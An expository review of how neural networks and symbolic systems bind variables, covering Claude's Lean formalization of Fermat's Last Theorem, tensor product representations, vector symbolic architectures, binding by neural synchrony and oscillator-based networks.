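Together these rules guarantee variable binding for any proof, including one about newly defined objects. But they apply only to the symbols as written. If Claude means to say that everyone loves someone but writes loves(y, x) instead of loves(x, y), the formula is still well formed, and the kernel has no record of what Claude meant. The model still has to choose the right variable for each role, state every condition, and use each name for the right thing.

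Claude's log contains failures of each kind. On the ninth day, a file produced "Ambiguous term" errors. Claude traced them to the name Gamma, which Lean's main mathematical library uses both for a function on complex numbers and for a family of groups. Lean could detect the clash, but Claude had to specify which Gamma the file needed.

On the last day, Claude confused the order of maps in a composition. If applying f and then m gives the same result as applying g and then m, we can conclude that f = g only if m sends different inputs to different outputs. This m, a kind of multiplication, did not. Claude had relied on a property that would have been enough if m came first. In role-and-filler terms, it had the right maps but treated one as if it were in a different position. It caught one such mistake while reasoning, but in a second case it approved a lemma and found the error only after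 another agent objected. That lemma was false as written, partly because it also lacked a condition on two of its maps.

The kernel would have rejected any proof of the false lemma, but nothing in Lean would have stopped the agents from searching for one. So agents usually reviewed one another's statements before trying to prove them. A mistaken lemma could waste time without making the final theorem wrong, because the kernel checks every use of a lemma against its actual statement. Only the goal had to match people's intentions. Anthropic used a separate tool to confirm that the goal was identical to a reference version, and a second, independently written kernel accepted the whole proof. A second kernel is useful because checkers can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a Lean bug, since patched, that let a bogus proof appear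 checked.

Human mathematicians also leave bindings and conditions for the reader to fill in. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a still larger project, in which staff at Axiom Math directed dozens of agents for 24 days. The agents translated the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of about 15,000 pages, into 43.1 million lines of Lean. Most of the problems they found in the published arguments were minor, such as misprints and dropped hypotheses, but 34 were more noteworthy. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues say in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that one argument was flawed and they had to take a different route.

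### The advocates' case

Artur d'Avila Garcez gives perhaps the fullest recent defence of combining networks with logic. His *Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) uses the relation "greater than" as an example. One network might learn from pictures which of two towers is taller, and another which of two handwritten digits is larger. Both relations obey the rule that if A exceeds B and B exceeds C, then A exceeds C. Once someone extracts this rule from a network, it holds for any number of towers or digits, including sizes far outside the training data.

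He also argues that symbols stop errors from building up. If each step of a calculation is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, a chain of 100 steps is entirely right only about 37% of the time. Applying a rule such as "A implies B" adds no error, however long the chain. To find the mother of the singer of "Superstition", a system first has to identify Stevie Wonder and then look up his mother. Exact rules add no error in the second step, but they cannot correct a mistake in the first, so if a network names the wrong singer, the system will find the wrong mother.

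Marcus makes the broader claim that the most successful recent systems are already hybrids. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), he argues that networks learn well but generalize poorly, that symbolic systems do the reverse, and that explicit variables and operations over them are indispensable. *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (2026) applies this argument to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Its leaked source code included a 3,167-line conventional program with 486 branch points, which Marcus takes as evidence that even Anthropic does not trust a language model alone. He also counts code interpreters and AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, as hybrids. D'Avila Garcez similarly considers an agent neurosymbolic if it runs the code it writes, but not a language model that only has symbols as input and output.

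By this definition the Fermat proof is a success for hybrids, and its 13 million lines would have been hard to trust without a checker. Marcus goes further and says that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling. He offers no comparison that changes either the model or the symbolic part while keeping the other the same, which he would need to show this. The Fermat work is also evidence in favour of networks, because a network, not Lean, wrote the 29,511 theorems and their proofs. The network could try again after each rejection, but it must often have put the right variable in the right place.

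### Objections and replies

Greff and colleagues would rather have symbolic behaviour emerge inside the network, partly because hybrids need a lot of engineering for each task, which is a problem wherever expert knowledge is lacking. In NS-VQA, for example, people chose the list of attributes and wrote the modules to cover the kinds of question in CLEVR. *Closed Loop Neural-Symbolic Learning* (2020), which builds on NS-VQA, also stores a dictionary that links words to modules, such as "how many" to "count".

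Advocates reply that systems can learn much of this. *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (2019) presents a successor that needs no example programs or attribute labels. *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks* points out that large language models can now generate rules and facts that people used to write by hand. The Fermat proof supports this reply, since Lean is a general language that nobody designed for that theorem. Outside mathematics and programming, the objection still has force. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus praises a 2026 hybrid by Timothy Duggan and colleagues for using almost a hundred times less energy than the neural system it was compared with. But he concedes that the hybrid is "purpose-built" and that a general system would have to work out for itself what each situation requires.

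Greff and colleagues also object to the rigid interface between the network and the symbolic program. In NS-VQA, the executor receives only a list of labels and coordinates. If the list has no column for scratches, the executor lacks the information to answer a question about a scratch on the cube, even if the first network clearly detected it. The set of labels is fixed, so it can't adapt during training the way layers of a single network can adapt to one another.

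Later designs separate the network and the symbolic program less strictly. The Concept Learner replaces the purely symbolic executor with a "quasi-symbolic" one and learns visual concepts, words and sentence structure together. With Lean, the model submits a proof as text, receives any error message as text, and revises the proof. This corrects the current proof without changing the model's weights, so it is a weaker kind of adaptation than Greff and colleagues want. The tightly coupled systems that Besold and colleagues describe would come closer, but they depend on extracting rules from trained networks. D'Avila Garcez calls this extraction the main bottleneck, and for models the size of today's language models "a daunting task, if not impossible".

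The most basic objection to hybrid systems is that explicit symbols are unnecessary. Greff and colleagues argue that the brain shows a network can behave like a symbol manipulator without having symbolic parts built in. Classicists would dispute the example, since they think the brain does implement symbols. Advocates of hybrids can accept it and still argue that explicit symbols are more reliable. When Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, it had a critical gap that took him a year to repair. Brains can find such proofs, but people who want to be certain a proof is correct write it out in symbols and have a machine check it.

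Even with a perfect symbolic program, the network still has to find the objects. The executor in NS-VQA never receives the image, so if the scene parser merges two touching cubes or gives one the colour of the other, the error carries through every later step. The parser also discards any candidate object with a confidence score below 0.9, so a partly hidden sphere may be missing when the program counts spheres. Advocates regard this division of labour as the purpose of a hybrid, because networks are best at perception. That is a fair defence, but it means that the symbolic half only preserves bindings the network has already made. Proofs are a favourable case because mathematics already comes as separate symbols, whereas a system that starts from pixels or sound has to form its symbols first.

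## Binding by combining vectors

A network can also keep bindings in its own activity, without passing them to a separate program, by combining each role's vector with its filler's vector. Smolensky (1990) developed a general way to do this in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, partly in response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. He wanted roles as well as fillers to be distributed, so that every unit could take part in every binding. He also warned that a network that merely ran a symbolic program would be as brittle as the program.

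### Multiplying fillers by roles

In Smolensky's method, a network binds a filler to a role by taking the outer product, or tensor product, of their vectors. It stores several bindings by adding their products, and retrieves a filler by multiplying the sum by a role vector. If the filler $f$ has $n$ numbers and the role $r$ has $m$, then $f \otimes r$ is an $n \times m$ table whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $f_i r_j$.

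For example, let Mary be (1,0) and John be (0,1), and let the role of lover be (1,1) and the role of beloved be (1,−1). "Mary loves John" is then

$$\text{Mary} \otimes \text{lover} + \text{John} \otimes \text{beloved} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&-1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

"John loves Mary" is

$$\text{John} \otimes \text{lover} + \text{Mary} \otimes \text{beloved} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

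The two sentences have the same fillers and the same roles, but different matrices. To find the lover in the first sentence, we multiply its matrix by (1,1), which gives (2,0), and halve the result to get (1,0), or Mary. Multiplying by (1,−1) and halving gives (0,1), or John. This works because

$$\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) r_k = \sum_i f_i \,(r_i \cdot r_k).$$

Lover and beloved have a dot product of 1·1 + 1·(−1) = 0, so John drops out when we ask for the lover. The dot product of lover with itself is 2, so we have to halve the answer. We can also multiply the same matrix by Mary's vector from the left, which gives (1,1), the role she fills. Including the verb would require a third role and longer role vectors.

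A network can bind fillers to roles using one binding unit for every pair of a filler unit and a role unit. Each binding unit multiplies the activations of its pair and adds the product to its current activation. With one set of filler and role units, the network creates bindings one at a time but can hold many at once. Smolensky thought human vision was similar, in that people maintain a huge number of bindings between properties and locations but, in any period of roughly 50 milliseconds, can establish new ones only for a small region.

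Many older codes are special cases of this one. If lover is (1,0) and beloved is (0,1), each column of the matrix is a separate register that holds the filler of one role. If each filler also has a single unit, as Mary and John do here, each entry is a unit such as "Mary-lover", the kind of feature Fodor and Pylyshyn criticized.

### Roles that overlap

Retrieval with the role vector itself is exact only if the roles are orthogonal, meaning that their dot products with one another are 0. Suppose lover is (1,0) and beloved is (1,1). "Mary loves John" becomes

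$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

and multiplying it by (1,0) gives (1,1), which is Mary and John at equal strength. Smolensky shows that exact retrieval is still possible as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. The network then needs a separate unbinding vector for each role, whose dot product is 1 with that role and 0 with every other role. For lover this is (1,−1), and it returns (1,0), as it should.

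With $N$ role units, at most $N$ roles can meet this condition. A network can use more roles than that, but retrieval becomes less accurate. If the role vectors are random and have length 1, the filler of one role intrudes on another with an average strength of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi (N-1)}}.$$

With 101 role units this is about 0.08, so at about 13 bindings the intrusions together are as strong as the right answer. Smolensky calls the estimate very conservative, because it adds up the sizes of the errors even though errors of opposite sign partly cancel. Each additional binding makes all the others slightly less clear, whereas a computer with 13 registers would hold 13 items perfectly and have no room for a fourteenth.

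### Several facts at once

Tensor products with general roles such as agent and patient do not resolve Fodor and Pylyshyn's case of thinking at the same time that John loves Mary and that Bill hates Sally. Smolensky describes the same problem with strings of letters. If a network binds each letter to its position, adding the representations of *ab* and *cd* gives the same result as adding those of *ad* and *cb*.

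His remedy is to use roles that include the context. The letter *a* fills the role "left neighbour of *b*", which is itself a product of two vectors. For sentences, this amounts to multiplying the relation and both participants together:

$$\text{loves} \otimes \text{John} \otimes \text{Mary} + \text{hates} \otimes \text{Bill} \otimes \text{Sally}.$$

Exchanging Mary and Sally now changes the total. The products resemble the specific features Fodor and Pylyshyn considered, such as "agent of a loving of Mary", but a network doesn't need to learn them one by one, because the same multiplication produces all of them from the vectors for John, Mary and loves.

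The disadvantage is that the product gets large quickly. Three vectors of 100 numbers each have a product with a million entries. Nesting also increases the size, because in "Sue thinks that Mary loves John" the whole matrix for "Mary loves John" becomes the filler of another role. With 100 filler units and 100 role units, a simple sentence takes 10,000 binding units, a sentence inside a sentence takes 1,000,000, and one more level takes 100 million.

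### Keeping vectors the same size

Tony Plate, in a 1994 doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto, avoided this growth with holographic reduced representations. They replace the outer product with circular convolution, which combines two vectors of length $n$ into a third vector of length $n$:

$$(a \circledast b)_j = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} a_k\, b_{j-k},$$

where the positions run from 0 to $n-1$ and wrap around, so that position −1 is the last one. With three numbers in each vector, for instance, the first number of the result is $a_0b_0 + a_1b_2 + a_2b_1$. The operation computes all the entries of the outer product and then adds them up in $n$ groups.

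"Mary loves John" is now $t = \text{lover} \circledast \text{Mary} + \text{beloved} \circledast \text{John}$. To find the lover, the network convolves $t$ with a rearranged copy of the lover vector, in which the first number stays in place and the rest are in reverse order. With long random vectors, the result is Mary's vector plus noise. The noise comes partly from John's binding and partly from the rearranged copy, which only approximately undoes Mary's binding. A clean-up memory, which stores the vectors of all known items, then returns the one most similar to the result.

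We can estimate how long the vectors have to be. Suppose their entries are random numbers with mean 0 and variance $1/n$. Retrieving one filler from a sum of $k$ bindings then adds noise with a variance of about $k/n$ to each entry. If the clean-up memory holds $m$ vectors and the chance of picking a wrong one should be at most $q$, treating the noise as normally distributed gives roughly

$$n \approx 4k \ln(m/q).$$

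A vector would need about 550 units to hold ten bindings with a vocabulary of 10,000 known items and a 1% chance of error. The outer product of two vectors of that length has 302,500 entries. The required length doubles if the number of bindings doubles, but increases by only about 28 units if the vocabulary does.

The clean-up memory limits what the scheme can do with new structures. Adding a new name is easy, because the system can assign it a random vector and store it. But when the network retrieves "Mary loves John" from "Sue thinks that Mary loves John", the resulting vector is noisy. If the network has never stored the inner sentence as an item, it can't clean the vector up, and retrieving Mary from it adds more noise. Vectors of fixed size can therefore represent deeply nested structures, but retrieval gets noisier with each level unless the inner structures have been stored.

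In *Vector Symbolic Architectures Answer Jackendoff's Challenges for Cognitive Neuroscience*, Gayler introduced the name "vector symbolic architectures" for schemes that bind without making vectors longer. Pentti Kanerva's version uses strings of 0s and 1s. Gayler's version multiplies vectors entry by entry. If lover is (1,1,−1,−1) and Mary is (1,−1,1,−1), their binding is (1,−1,−1,1). Multiplying this by lover again returns Mary, because each entry of lover is 1 or −1, so its square is 1.

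| Scheme | Binding operation | Length after binding two vectors of length $n$ |
|---|---|---|
| Smolensky's tensor products | outer product | $n^2$ |
| Plate's holographic reduced representations | circular convolution | $n$ |
| Kanerva's spatter codes | exclusive or (1 where the two digits differ) | $n$ |
| Gayler's Multiply, Add, Permute coding | entry-by-entry multiplication | $n$ |

### Jackendoff's four challenges

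In *Foundations of Language* (2002), the linguist Ray Jackendoff listed four things about language that a theory of the brain has to explain and that he thought typical neural networks could not. Gayler used vector symbolic architectures to explain each of them.

**The massiveness of the binding problem.** Jackendoff's example is "The little star's beside a big star". Gayler counts about 130 items and 160 relations in Jackendoff's analysis of the sentence's sounds, syntax, meaning and spatial layout, far more than in a scene with two coloured shapes. A listener has to build this structure in the time it takes to understand the sentence, even if the sentence is new. Gayler replies that multiplying vectors takes a single pass through a layer of units and works equally well for familiar and unfamiliar combinations. This addresses speed and novelty, but not how to work out which items to bind.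 Gayler concedes that no architecture then available could compose structures freely from its input.

**The problem of 2.** The sentence mentions two stars, and adding the vector for "star" to itself only gives a stronger "star". Binding each star to its size, as in little∗star + big∗star, distinguishes them. But little∗star + red∗star equals (little + red)∗star, which could also describe one star that is both little and red. Gayler's solution gives each object a frame, a label that multiplies all of its properties. The system computes this label by shuffling the order of the entries in the object's description. Two objects with identical descriptions therefore get identical labels and can't be distinguished, which Gayler finds "quite reasonable". It is less reasonable for Marcus's two identical cups, because people can tell them apart and count them. To do the same, a system would have to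 include the cups' locations or give each cup an arbitrary label.

**Variables.** The rules of a grammar apply to words and phrases that a speaker has never combined before. Gayler represents a variable as an ordinary vector and gives it a value by binding. His scheme can also replace one item with another. Multiplying x∗y by x∗b gives b∗y, because the two copies of x cancel. The same step replaces x with b everywhere in x∗y + x∗z. Because this works for any vectors, including ones the system has never used, it is a real operation over variables.

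People seem to use the same linguistic structures in working memory and long-term memory, and can learn a new one from a single example. Most network models, however, keep current information in activations and lasting knowledge in slowly changing weights. In vector symbolic architectures, both kinds of memory contain vectors of the same length, and storing a new association takes one addition. Gayler showed that the two memories can share a format, but not that brains use it.

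The answers to the problem of 2 depend on binding making similar things dissimilar. *Tensors and compositionality in neural systems* presents this as a defect in tensor products. If cactus and penguin have a dot product of 0, then

$$(\text{fuzzy} \otimes \text{cactus}) \cdot (\text{fuzzy} \otimes \text{penguin}) = (\text{fuzzy} \cdot \text{fuzzy})(\text{cactus} \cdot \text{penguin}) = 0,$$

so the code registers no similarity between a fuzzy cactus and a fuzzy penguin. In the behavioural experiments that *Tensors and compositionality in neural systems* reports, people judged things in the same role to be similar even when they judged the things themselves to be dissimilar. A defender could reply that people first retrieve the shared property and then compare. The result still counts against the simplest theory, in which people judge similarity by comparing the bound vectors directly.

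### Whether the constituents are really there

*Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (Fodor and McLaughlin, 1991), a reply to Smolensky first published in 1990, denies that tensor products have constituents in the sense that matters. It defines a Classical constituent of an expression as one that is present whenever the whole expression is. For example, nobody can write "Mary loves John" without writing "Mary". But the binding units can hold the matrix for "Mary loves John" while no units anywhere hold Mary's pattern, (1,0). Neither (1,0) nor (0,1) is even a row or column of that matrix.

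Fodor and McLaughlin's main conclusion is that no process can respond to a pattern that is not active, because such a pattern can't cause anything. A symbolic process, by contrast, can respond to "Mary" because that symbol is physically there. According to Aydede's *Language of Thought*, they grant that tensor products might have constituents "in an extended sense", but argue that at most these vectors represent a structure without having one.

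They also object that tensor products do not make systematicity necessary. Smolensky could wire a network so that it can represent aRb if and only if it can represent bRa, but he could just as well make its ability to represent aRb depend in the same way on something unrelated, such as zSq.

Smolensky's eventual answer was 67 pages long, according to *Classical constituents in Smolensky's ICS architecture* (McLaughlin, 1997). Part of the answer compares constituents to the notes in a chord, which have separate effects on a listener even though they reach the ear as one complex wave. The comparison is weak, because each note produces a wave, whereas a network can compute a tensor product without Mary's pattern ever having been active.

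Smolensky's better argument is that the constituents are indispensable for explaining what the network does. Our example shows why. Changing the sign of the second column turns the lover vector (1,1) into the beloved vector (1,−1) and vice versa. The same operation turns the matrix for "Mary loves John" into the matrix for "John loves Mary":

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

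The operation would also exchange any other two fillers, including ones the network had never processed. The network never extracts Mary or John, yet the decomposition into roles and fillers explains why the operation works for every sentence of this form.

Fodor and McLaughlin are right that (1,0) is not a separate event in the network. But replacing John with Bill changes the matrix, and changes every later result as the decomposition predicts. That dependence is enough to make a process sensitive to structure. Whether it also makes John's vector a cause depends on one's theory of causation, and no experiment on the network would settle it.

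Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, replies that Fodor and McLaughlin's objection about systematicity should address tensor product architectures rather than connectionist architecture in general. "Connectionist architecture" covers almost any massively parallel system that is not classical, so it guarantees little. But if a tensor product architecture has vectors for a, R and b and for the three roles, multiplication and addition guarantee that it can represent bRa as well as aRb. Hadley noted that if Fodor and McLaughlin's appeal to necessity defeated Smolensky's approach, it would probably defeat every other existing connectionist system too.

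Guarini's guarantee assumes that the designer has connected every filler unit to every role unit. Fodor and McLaughlin are right that networks don't have to be built this way, but symbol systems don't have to have a grammar without gaps either, as Goodale and Mascarenhas's restricted-grammar example showed. Both sides explain systematicity by choosing a particular architecture, and both still have to explain why the mind has that architecture.

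It remains disputed whether tensor products are an alternative to a language of thought or a version of one. Guarini considers them an alternative because a tensor product's parts need not be present. Aydede argues that a language of thought requires only representations with combinatorial structure and processes sensitive to that structure. How a system physically realizes the structure is, he argues, an implementation detail. Tensor product models that work would then be languages of thought, "even though new and potentially very exciting ones". *Connectionist Languages of Thought* also argues that the supposed counterexample does not refute Fodor and Pylyshyn's conclusion.

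Aydede's view fits the small example best. With orthogonal roles and an operation such as changing signs, the symbolic description of the network is exact. Smolensky's claim to offer something new is stronger where that description is only approximate, for example when roles overlap or too many bindings share the same units. Guarini adds cases in which the units respond nonlinearly, so that only an account of the individual units describes the processing completely. Smolensky (2012) later developed a framework for such systems, aiming to combine full grammatical competence with the statistical, imperfect performance of actual speakers. Fodor (1997) was still unconvinced by Smolensky's earlier work, and subtitled *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* "Why Smolensky's solution still doesn't work".

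### Learning to use products

The schemes described so far define how to combine vectors but not how a network would learn to do it. Gayler thought this was one reason few people knew of vector symbolic architectures. Researchers could train an ordinary network until it performed well, whereas these architectures depended on good design, which was harder. Smolensky had already considered the objection that networks should learn their own representations. He replied that the learning methods of 1990 seemed too weak, and that even if they improved, people would need this kind of analysis to understand what a network had learned.

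Smolensky observed in his paper that adding up outer products in binding units is mathematically the same as Hebbian learning, which changes each connection by the product of the activations at its two ends. A network can therefore keep its bindings in temporary connection weights, which is one way to make binding trainable. In the early 1990s, Jürgen Schmidhuber designed networks of this kind, in which one network with slowly learned weights sets the "fast weights" of another for each input.

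In 2018 Imanol Schlag and Schmidhuber combined this idea with tensor products in TPR-RNN, a recurrent network that reads short stories and answers questions about them. The network learned its own vectors for entities and relations, bound them by multiplication and added the results to a memory. The designers supplied the multiplication, so its success shows that gradual learning can produce usable roles and fillers, but not that a network would invent the binding operation by itself. In 2021 Schlag and Schmidhuber showed with Kazuki Irie that attention without the softmax function is also equivalent to storing and retrieving with outer products.

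McCoy (2025) presents the bolder hypothesis that ordinary networks arrive at tensor products without anyone designing them to. He, Tal Linzen, Ewan Dunbar and Smolensky had tested this in 2019 on recurrent networks. In one kind of task, an encoder turned a list of digits into a single vector, and a decoder used that vector to write the list out again. The test had three steps:

1. Choose a set of roles, such as positions counted from the left, so that a 7 in third place is the filler "7" in the role "third".
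2. Train a second model to reproduce the encoder's vectors. It learns a vector for every digit and role, adds up their tensor products, and passes the sum through a linear map.
3. Give the second model's vector to the original decoder and check whether it still writes out the correct list.

The substitute vectors worked very well for networks trained on such lists. Since the decoder never trained on the substitutes, they must preserve the information it uses. The test mainly shows that each binding makes a separate contribution to the total. It does not show that the encoder multiplies anything, because with a limited set of digits and positions, any code that adds up a fixed vector for each digit in each position is a linear map of some tensor product.

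Sentence encoders gave a weaker result. Giving every word the same role was enough to approximate the vectors of four popular models reasonably well, and more elaborate roles improved the fit only slightly. A code that gives every word the same role is a bag of words, which does not record who loves whom.

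## Binding by the timing of activity

A network can also use timing to keep bindings apart. In 1981 von der Malsburg proposed that neurons coding features of the same object fire together, and at a different time from neurons coding features of another object. Neuroscientists call this binding by synchrony. Shadlen and Movshon (1999), in *Synchrony Unbound*, explain that each neuron then carries two signals. Its firing rate shows how well the input matches its preferred feature, and the timing of its spikes (the brief pulses neurons send one another) shows which object the feature belongs to.

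### Two objects in two phases

Take the four units for red, blue, square and circle again, and suppose that their activity repeats every 25 milliseconds. Each object gets its own phase, which is a particular moment in the cycle:

| Scene | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Sum over the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square, blue circle | (1,0,1,0) | (0,1,0,1) | (1,1,1,1) |
| Blue square, red circle | (0,1,1,0) | (1,0,0,1) | (1,1,1,1) |

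The sums are still identical, so a unit that only counts incoming spikes responds the same way to both scenes. But a unit that fires only when spikes from "red" and "square" arrive together responds to the first scene and not the second. The code is still compositional, because the same "red" unit represents every red object. It can also represent two red squares, since "red" and "square" then fire together twice per cycle.

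The number of separable phases limits how many objects the network can hold at once. Shadlen and Movshon note that the recorded rhythms have a cycle of about 25 milliseconds. If spikes count as synchronous when they fall within 5 to 10 milliseconds of one another, the cycle has room for two to five objects. Von der Malsburg had suggested a window of about 3 milliseconds, which would allow eight. If two objects share a phase, their features are superposed again. Adding units doesn't raise the limit, whereas with tensor products it makes room for more roles.

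### Reasoning with phases

In 1993 Lokendra Shastri and Venkat Ajjanagadde extended the idea to variable binding with SHRUTI, a network that draws quick, everyday inferences. SHRUTI has a unit for each person or thing and a unit for each role in a relation. When a role's unit fires in phase with Mary's unit, Mary fills that role.

Suppose the network has two rules: if x gives z to y, then y owns z, and if y owns z, then y can sell z. The first rule consists of a connection from "recipient" to "owner" and another from "gift" to "property". The second connects "owner" to "seller" and "property" to "goods". Each role unit fires in the same phase as the unit that drives it. When the network receives the fact that John gave Mary a book, activity spreads as follows:

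| Phase | Initial fact | After the first rule | After the second rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | John, giver | | |
| 2 | Mary, recipient | owner | seller |
| 3 | book, gift | property | goods |

"Seller" now fires with "Mary" and "goods" fires with "book", so the network has inferred that Mary can sell the book. None of the connections in the rules involves Mary or the book, so the same connections would work for any other filler that has a unit, including one the network has just acquired. In this sense, they implement rules over variables. But the designers chose these rules and connections, so SHRUTI does not show that a network would learn them.

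SHRUTI can represent John loving Mary while Bill hates Sally, because the lover and the hater are separate roles. It has more trouble with John loving Mary while Mary loves John. "Lover" and "beloved" then each fire in both people's phases, as they would if John and Mary each loved themselves. SHRUTI therefore has a few copies of the units for each relation, so it relies on separate units as well as separate times.

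John Hummel and Keith Holyoak's LISA (1997) uses synchrony with distributed representations to find analogies. "John" activates units for features such as human and male, and "lover" activates units for features of that role. To represent "John loves Mary", LISA fires the units for John and lover together, then those for Mary and beloved. If its memory contains "Bill likes Susan", the first pattern mostly excites the unit for Bill as the one who likes, and LISA learns that John corresponds to Bill. Synchrony lasts only as long as the units keep firing, so LISA uses a conjunctive unit to store each pairing of role and filler in long-term memory.

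### The dispute over synchrony in the brain

Wolf Singer and his colleagues provided the best-known evidence that brains use such a code. In 1989 they reported recordings from sites about 7 millimetres apart in the visual cortex of anaesthetized cats. The sites' spikes were most synchronized when one long bar of light covered both receptive fields (the regions of the visual field to which the neurons respond). Synchrony was weaker when two separate bars moved in the same direction, and weakest when they moved in opposite directions. Shadlen and Movshon object that the report gave only two such cases. They add that a long bar also excites the neurons in between, which could link the two sites whether or not the cat perceives one object.

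They also argue that synchrony could at most signal a binding. The brain would still have to work out which features belong together, which Greff and colleagues call the problem of segregation. Some neuron would also have to detect the signal, and a neuron that detects coincident spikes from "red" and "square" is in effect a "red square" unit, so the brain would still need a conjunctive code. SHRUTI may partly avoid this need, because its "owner" unit passes on the timing of whatever drives it and needs no detector for each possible owner. But it requires neurons to preserve precise timing over several steps.

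Neurons in the cortex may have difficulty detecting the synchronous spikes that signal binding, because each neuron receives several hundred excitatory spikes for every spike it sends. Shadlen and Movshon argue that within any 5 to 10 milliseconds, practically every spike coincides with others by chance. A neuron with few active inputs could pick out the meaningful coincidences, but it would hardly need synchrony to sort those inputs.

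Shadlen and Movshon proposed a direct test, which was to record from two neurons while a monkey reports whether the contours the neurons respond to belong to the same object. Roelfsema (2023), in *Solving the binding problem*, describes a similar experiment in which monkeys followed one curve with their attention while ignoring another. Neurons responding to parts of the same curve were no more synchronized than neurons responding to different curves, and in one monkey there was no synchrony at all. *Does neuronal synchrony underlie visual feature grouping* (2005) likewise found that synchrony in a motion-sensitive area of the cortex depended little on how features were grouped.

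Roelfsema, who had worked on synchrony with Singer in the 1990s, adds that fast synchrony fades within a few millimetres of cortex, while the neurons responding to a giraffe's head and legs can be centimetres apart. He also cites an experiment that used light to trigger spikes in the visual cortex of mice. The mice detected a given number of spikes equally well whether the light pulse lasted 3 or 100 milliseconds. This counts against the assumption that synchronous spikes have a stronger effect, though the task did not require binding.

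Roelfsema proposes instead that neurons for the features of an attended object fire faster. In the four-unit example, attending to the red square next to a blue circle might give (2,1,2,1), while attending to the blue square next to a red circle would give (1,2,2,1). When the monkeys followed a curve, firing rates rose first at its start and then farther along. In another experiment, researchers silenced the visual cortex of mice just after its initial response. The mice could still detect a striped patch on a plain grey background, but not a figure that differed from its background only in texture.

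Enhanced firing binds only one object at a time. With three objects in view, raising the firing rates of the neurons that respond to one leaves the features of the other two unbound, unless single neurons already code the combinations. Roelfsema accepts this limit and reports that people searching among several curves trace them one by one. A high firing rate could also result from high contrast, but the brain could distinguish the two causes by comparing these neurons with others that respond to contrast and are hardly affected by attention.

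Defenders argue that synchrony has advantages that firing rates lack. *Recurrent dynamics in the cerebral cortex*, written before Roelfsema's review, argues that neurons sensitive to coincidence can tell several groups apart in quick succession, and detect each group faster than they could by comparing rates. Synchrony would also be unaffected by changes in rate unrelated to binding. These advantages do not explain why synchrony failed to follow the monkeys' grouping of the curves. That experiment is the more direct evidence, and it favours Roelfsema. In a press release from his institute, which Medical Xpress republished as *How does our brain create a coherent image* (2023), Roelfsema said that many scientists still believe in synchrony.

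### Phase as a number

Artificial networks can use phases even if brains do not. They don't have to wait for a cycle to pass, because a unit can store its phase as a number alongside its strength. In a complex number $z = m e^{i\theta}$, the magnitude $m$ can represent how strongly a feature is present, and the angle $\theta$ can represent the object it belongs to. David Reichert and Thomas Serre added phases to an already trained network in 2013. In 2022, Sindy Löwe and colleagues trained a network with complex-valued activations from the start, but the network could handle only greyscale images of up to three simple shapes.

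Löwe, Lippe and colleagues (2023), in *Rotating Features for Object Discovery*, replaced the complex number with a vector of $n$ numbers. Its length represents the presence of a feature and its direction represents the object. Each unit adds up its weighted input vectors $z_k$ twice, once with their directions and once using only their lengths, and averages the results:

$$m = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big\|\sum_k w_k z_k + b\Big\| + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k w_k \|z_k\|.$$

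Suppose $b$ is 0 and three inputs of length 1 each have a weight of 1/3. If two point one way and the third points the opposite way, the first sum has length 1/3 and the second is 1, so $m = 2/3$. The result would also be 2/3 if the third input were 0. Features with opposite directions therefore don't interfere, and the network can process two objects with the same weights.

The network learned by reconstructing images from the lengths alone, without being given the objects' locations. Löwe and colleagues then found the objects by grouping the output vectors by direction. With $n = 2$ the network separated four shapes poorly, but with $n = 6$ it separated them perfectly, and it could also separate ten shapes with distinct colours and depths. More dimensions relax the limit on the number of phases, but only at the output. In the narrow middle layer, where the network compresses the image,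 Löwe and colleagues could extract at most two objects at a time.

The network also tended to group different shapes together if they had the same colour, unless it was also given depth information. For photographs, it needed features from DINO, a vision model already trained on large numbers of images.

### Networks of oscillators

Rotating features come to agree only indirectly, through training. A different approach makes units pull one another into agreement, using Yoshiki Kuramoto's model of how oscillators such as flashing fireflies synchronize. In its simplest form, each phase changes at the rate

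$$\dot\theta_i = \omega_i + \sum_j J_{ij}\sin(\theta_j - \theta_i),$$

where $\omega_i$ is the oscillator's natural frequency. A positive connection $J_{ij}$ pulls $\theta_i$ towards $\theta_j$, and a negative one pushes it away.

Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*, built a trainable version, AKOrN, in which each oscillator is a vector $x_i$ of length 1. At every step the network computes

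$$\Delta x_i = \Omega_i x_i + \mathrm{Proj}_{x_i}\Big(c_i + \sum_j J_{ij}x_j\Big), \qquad x_i \leftarrow \frac{x_i + \gamma\,\Delta x_i}{\|x_i + \gamma\,\Delta x_i\|}.$$

Here $\Omega_i$ is a matrix that makes the oscillator rotate by itself, $c_i$ is the input from the image or the previous layer, and $\gamma$ is the step size. The projection $\mathrm{Proj}_x(y) = y - (y \cdot x)\,x$ keeps only the part of the pull that changes the vector's direction. For example, if $x_i$ is (1, 0), the total pull is (0.6, 0.8) and there is no rotation, the projection leaves (0, 0.8). With $\gamma = 0.5$, adding this step to $x_i$ gives (1, 0.4), which becomes about (0.93, 0.37) after rescaling to length 1. The connections $J_{ij}$ can be fixed weights or attention weights that change with the input.

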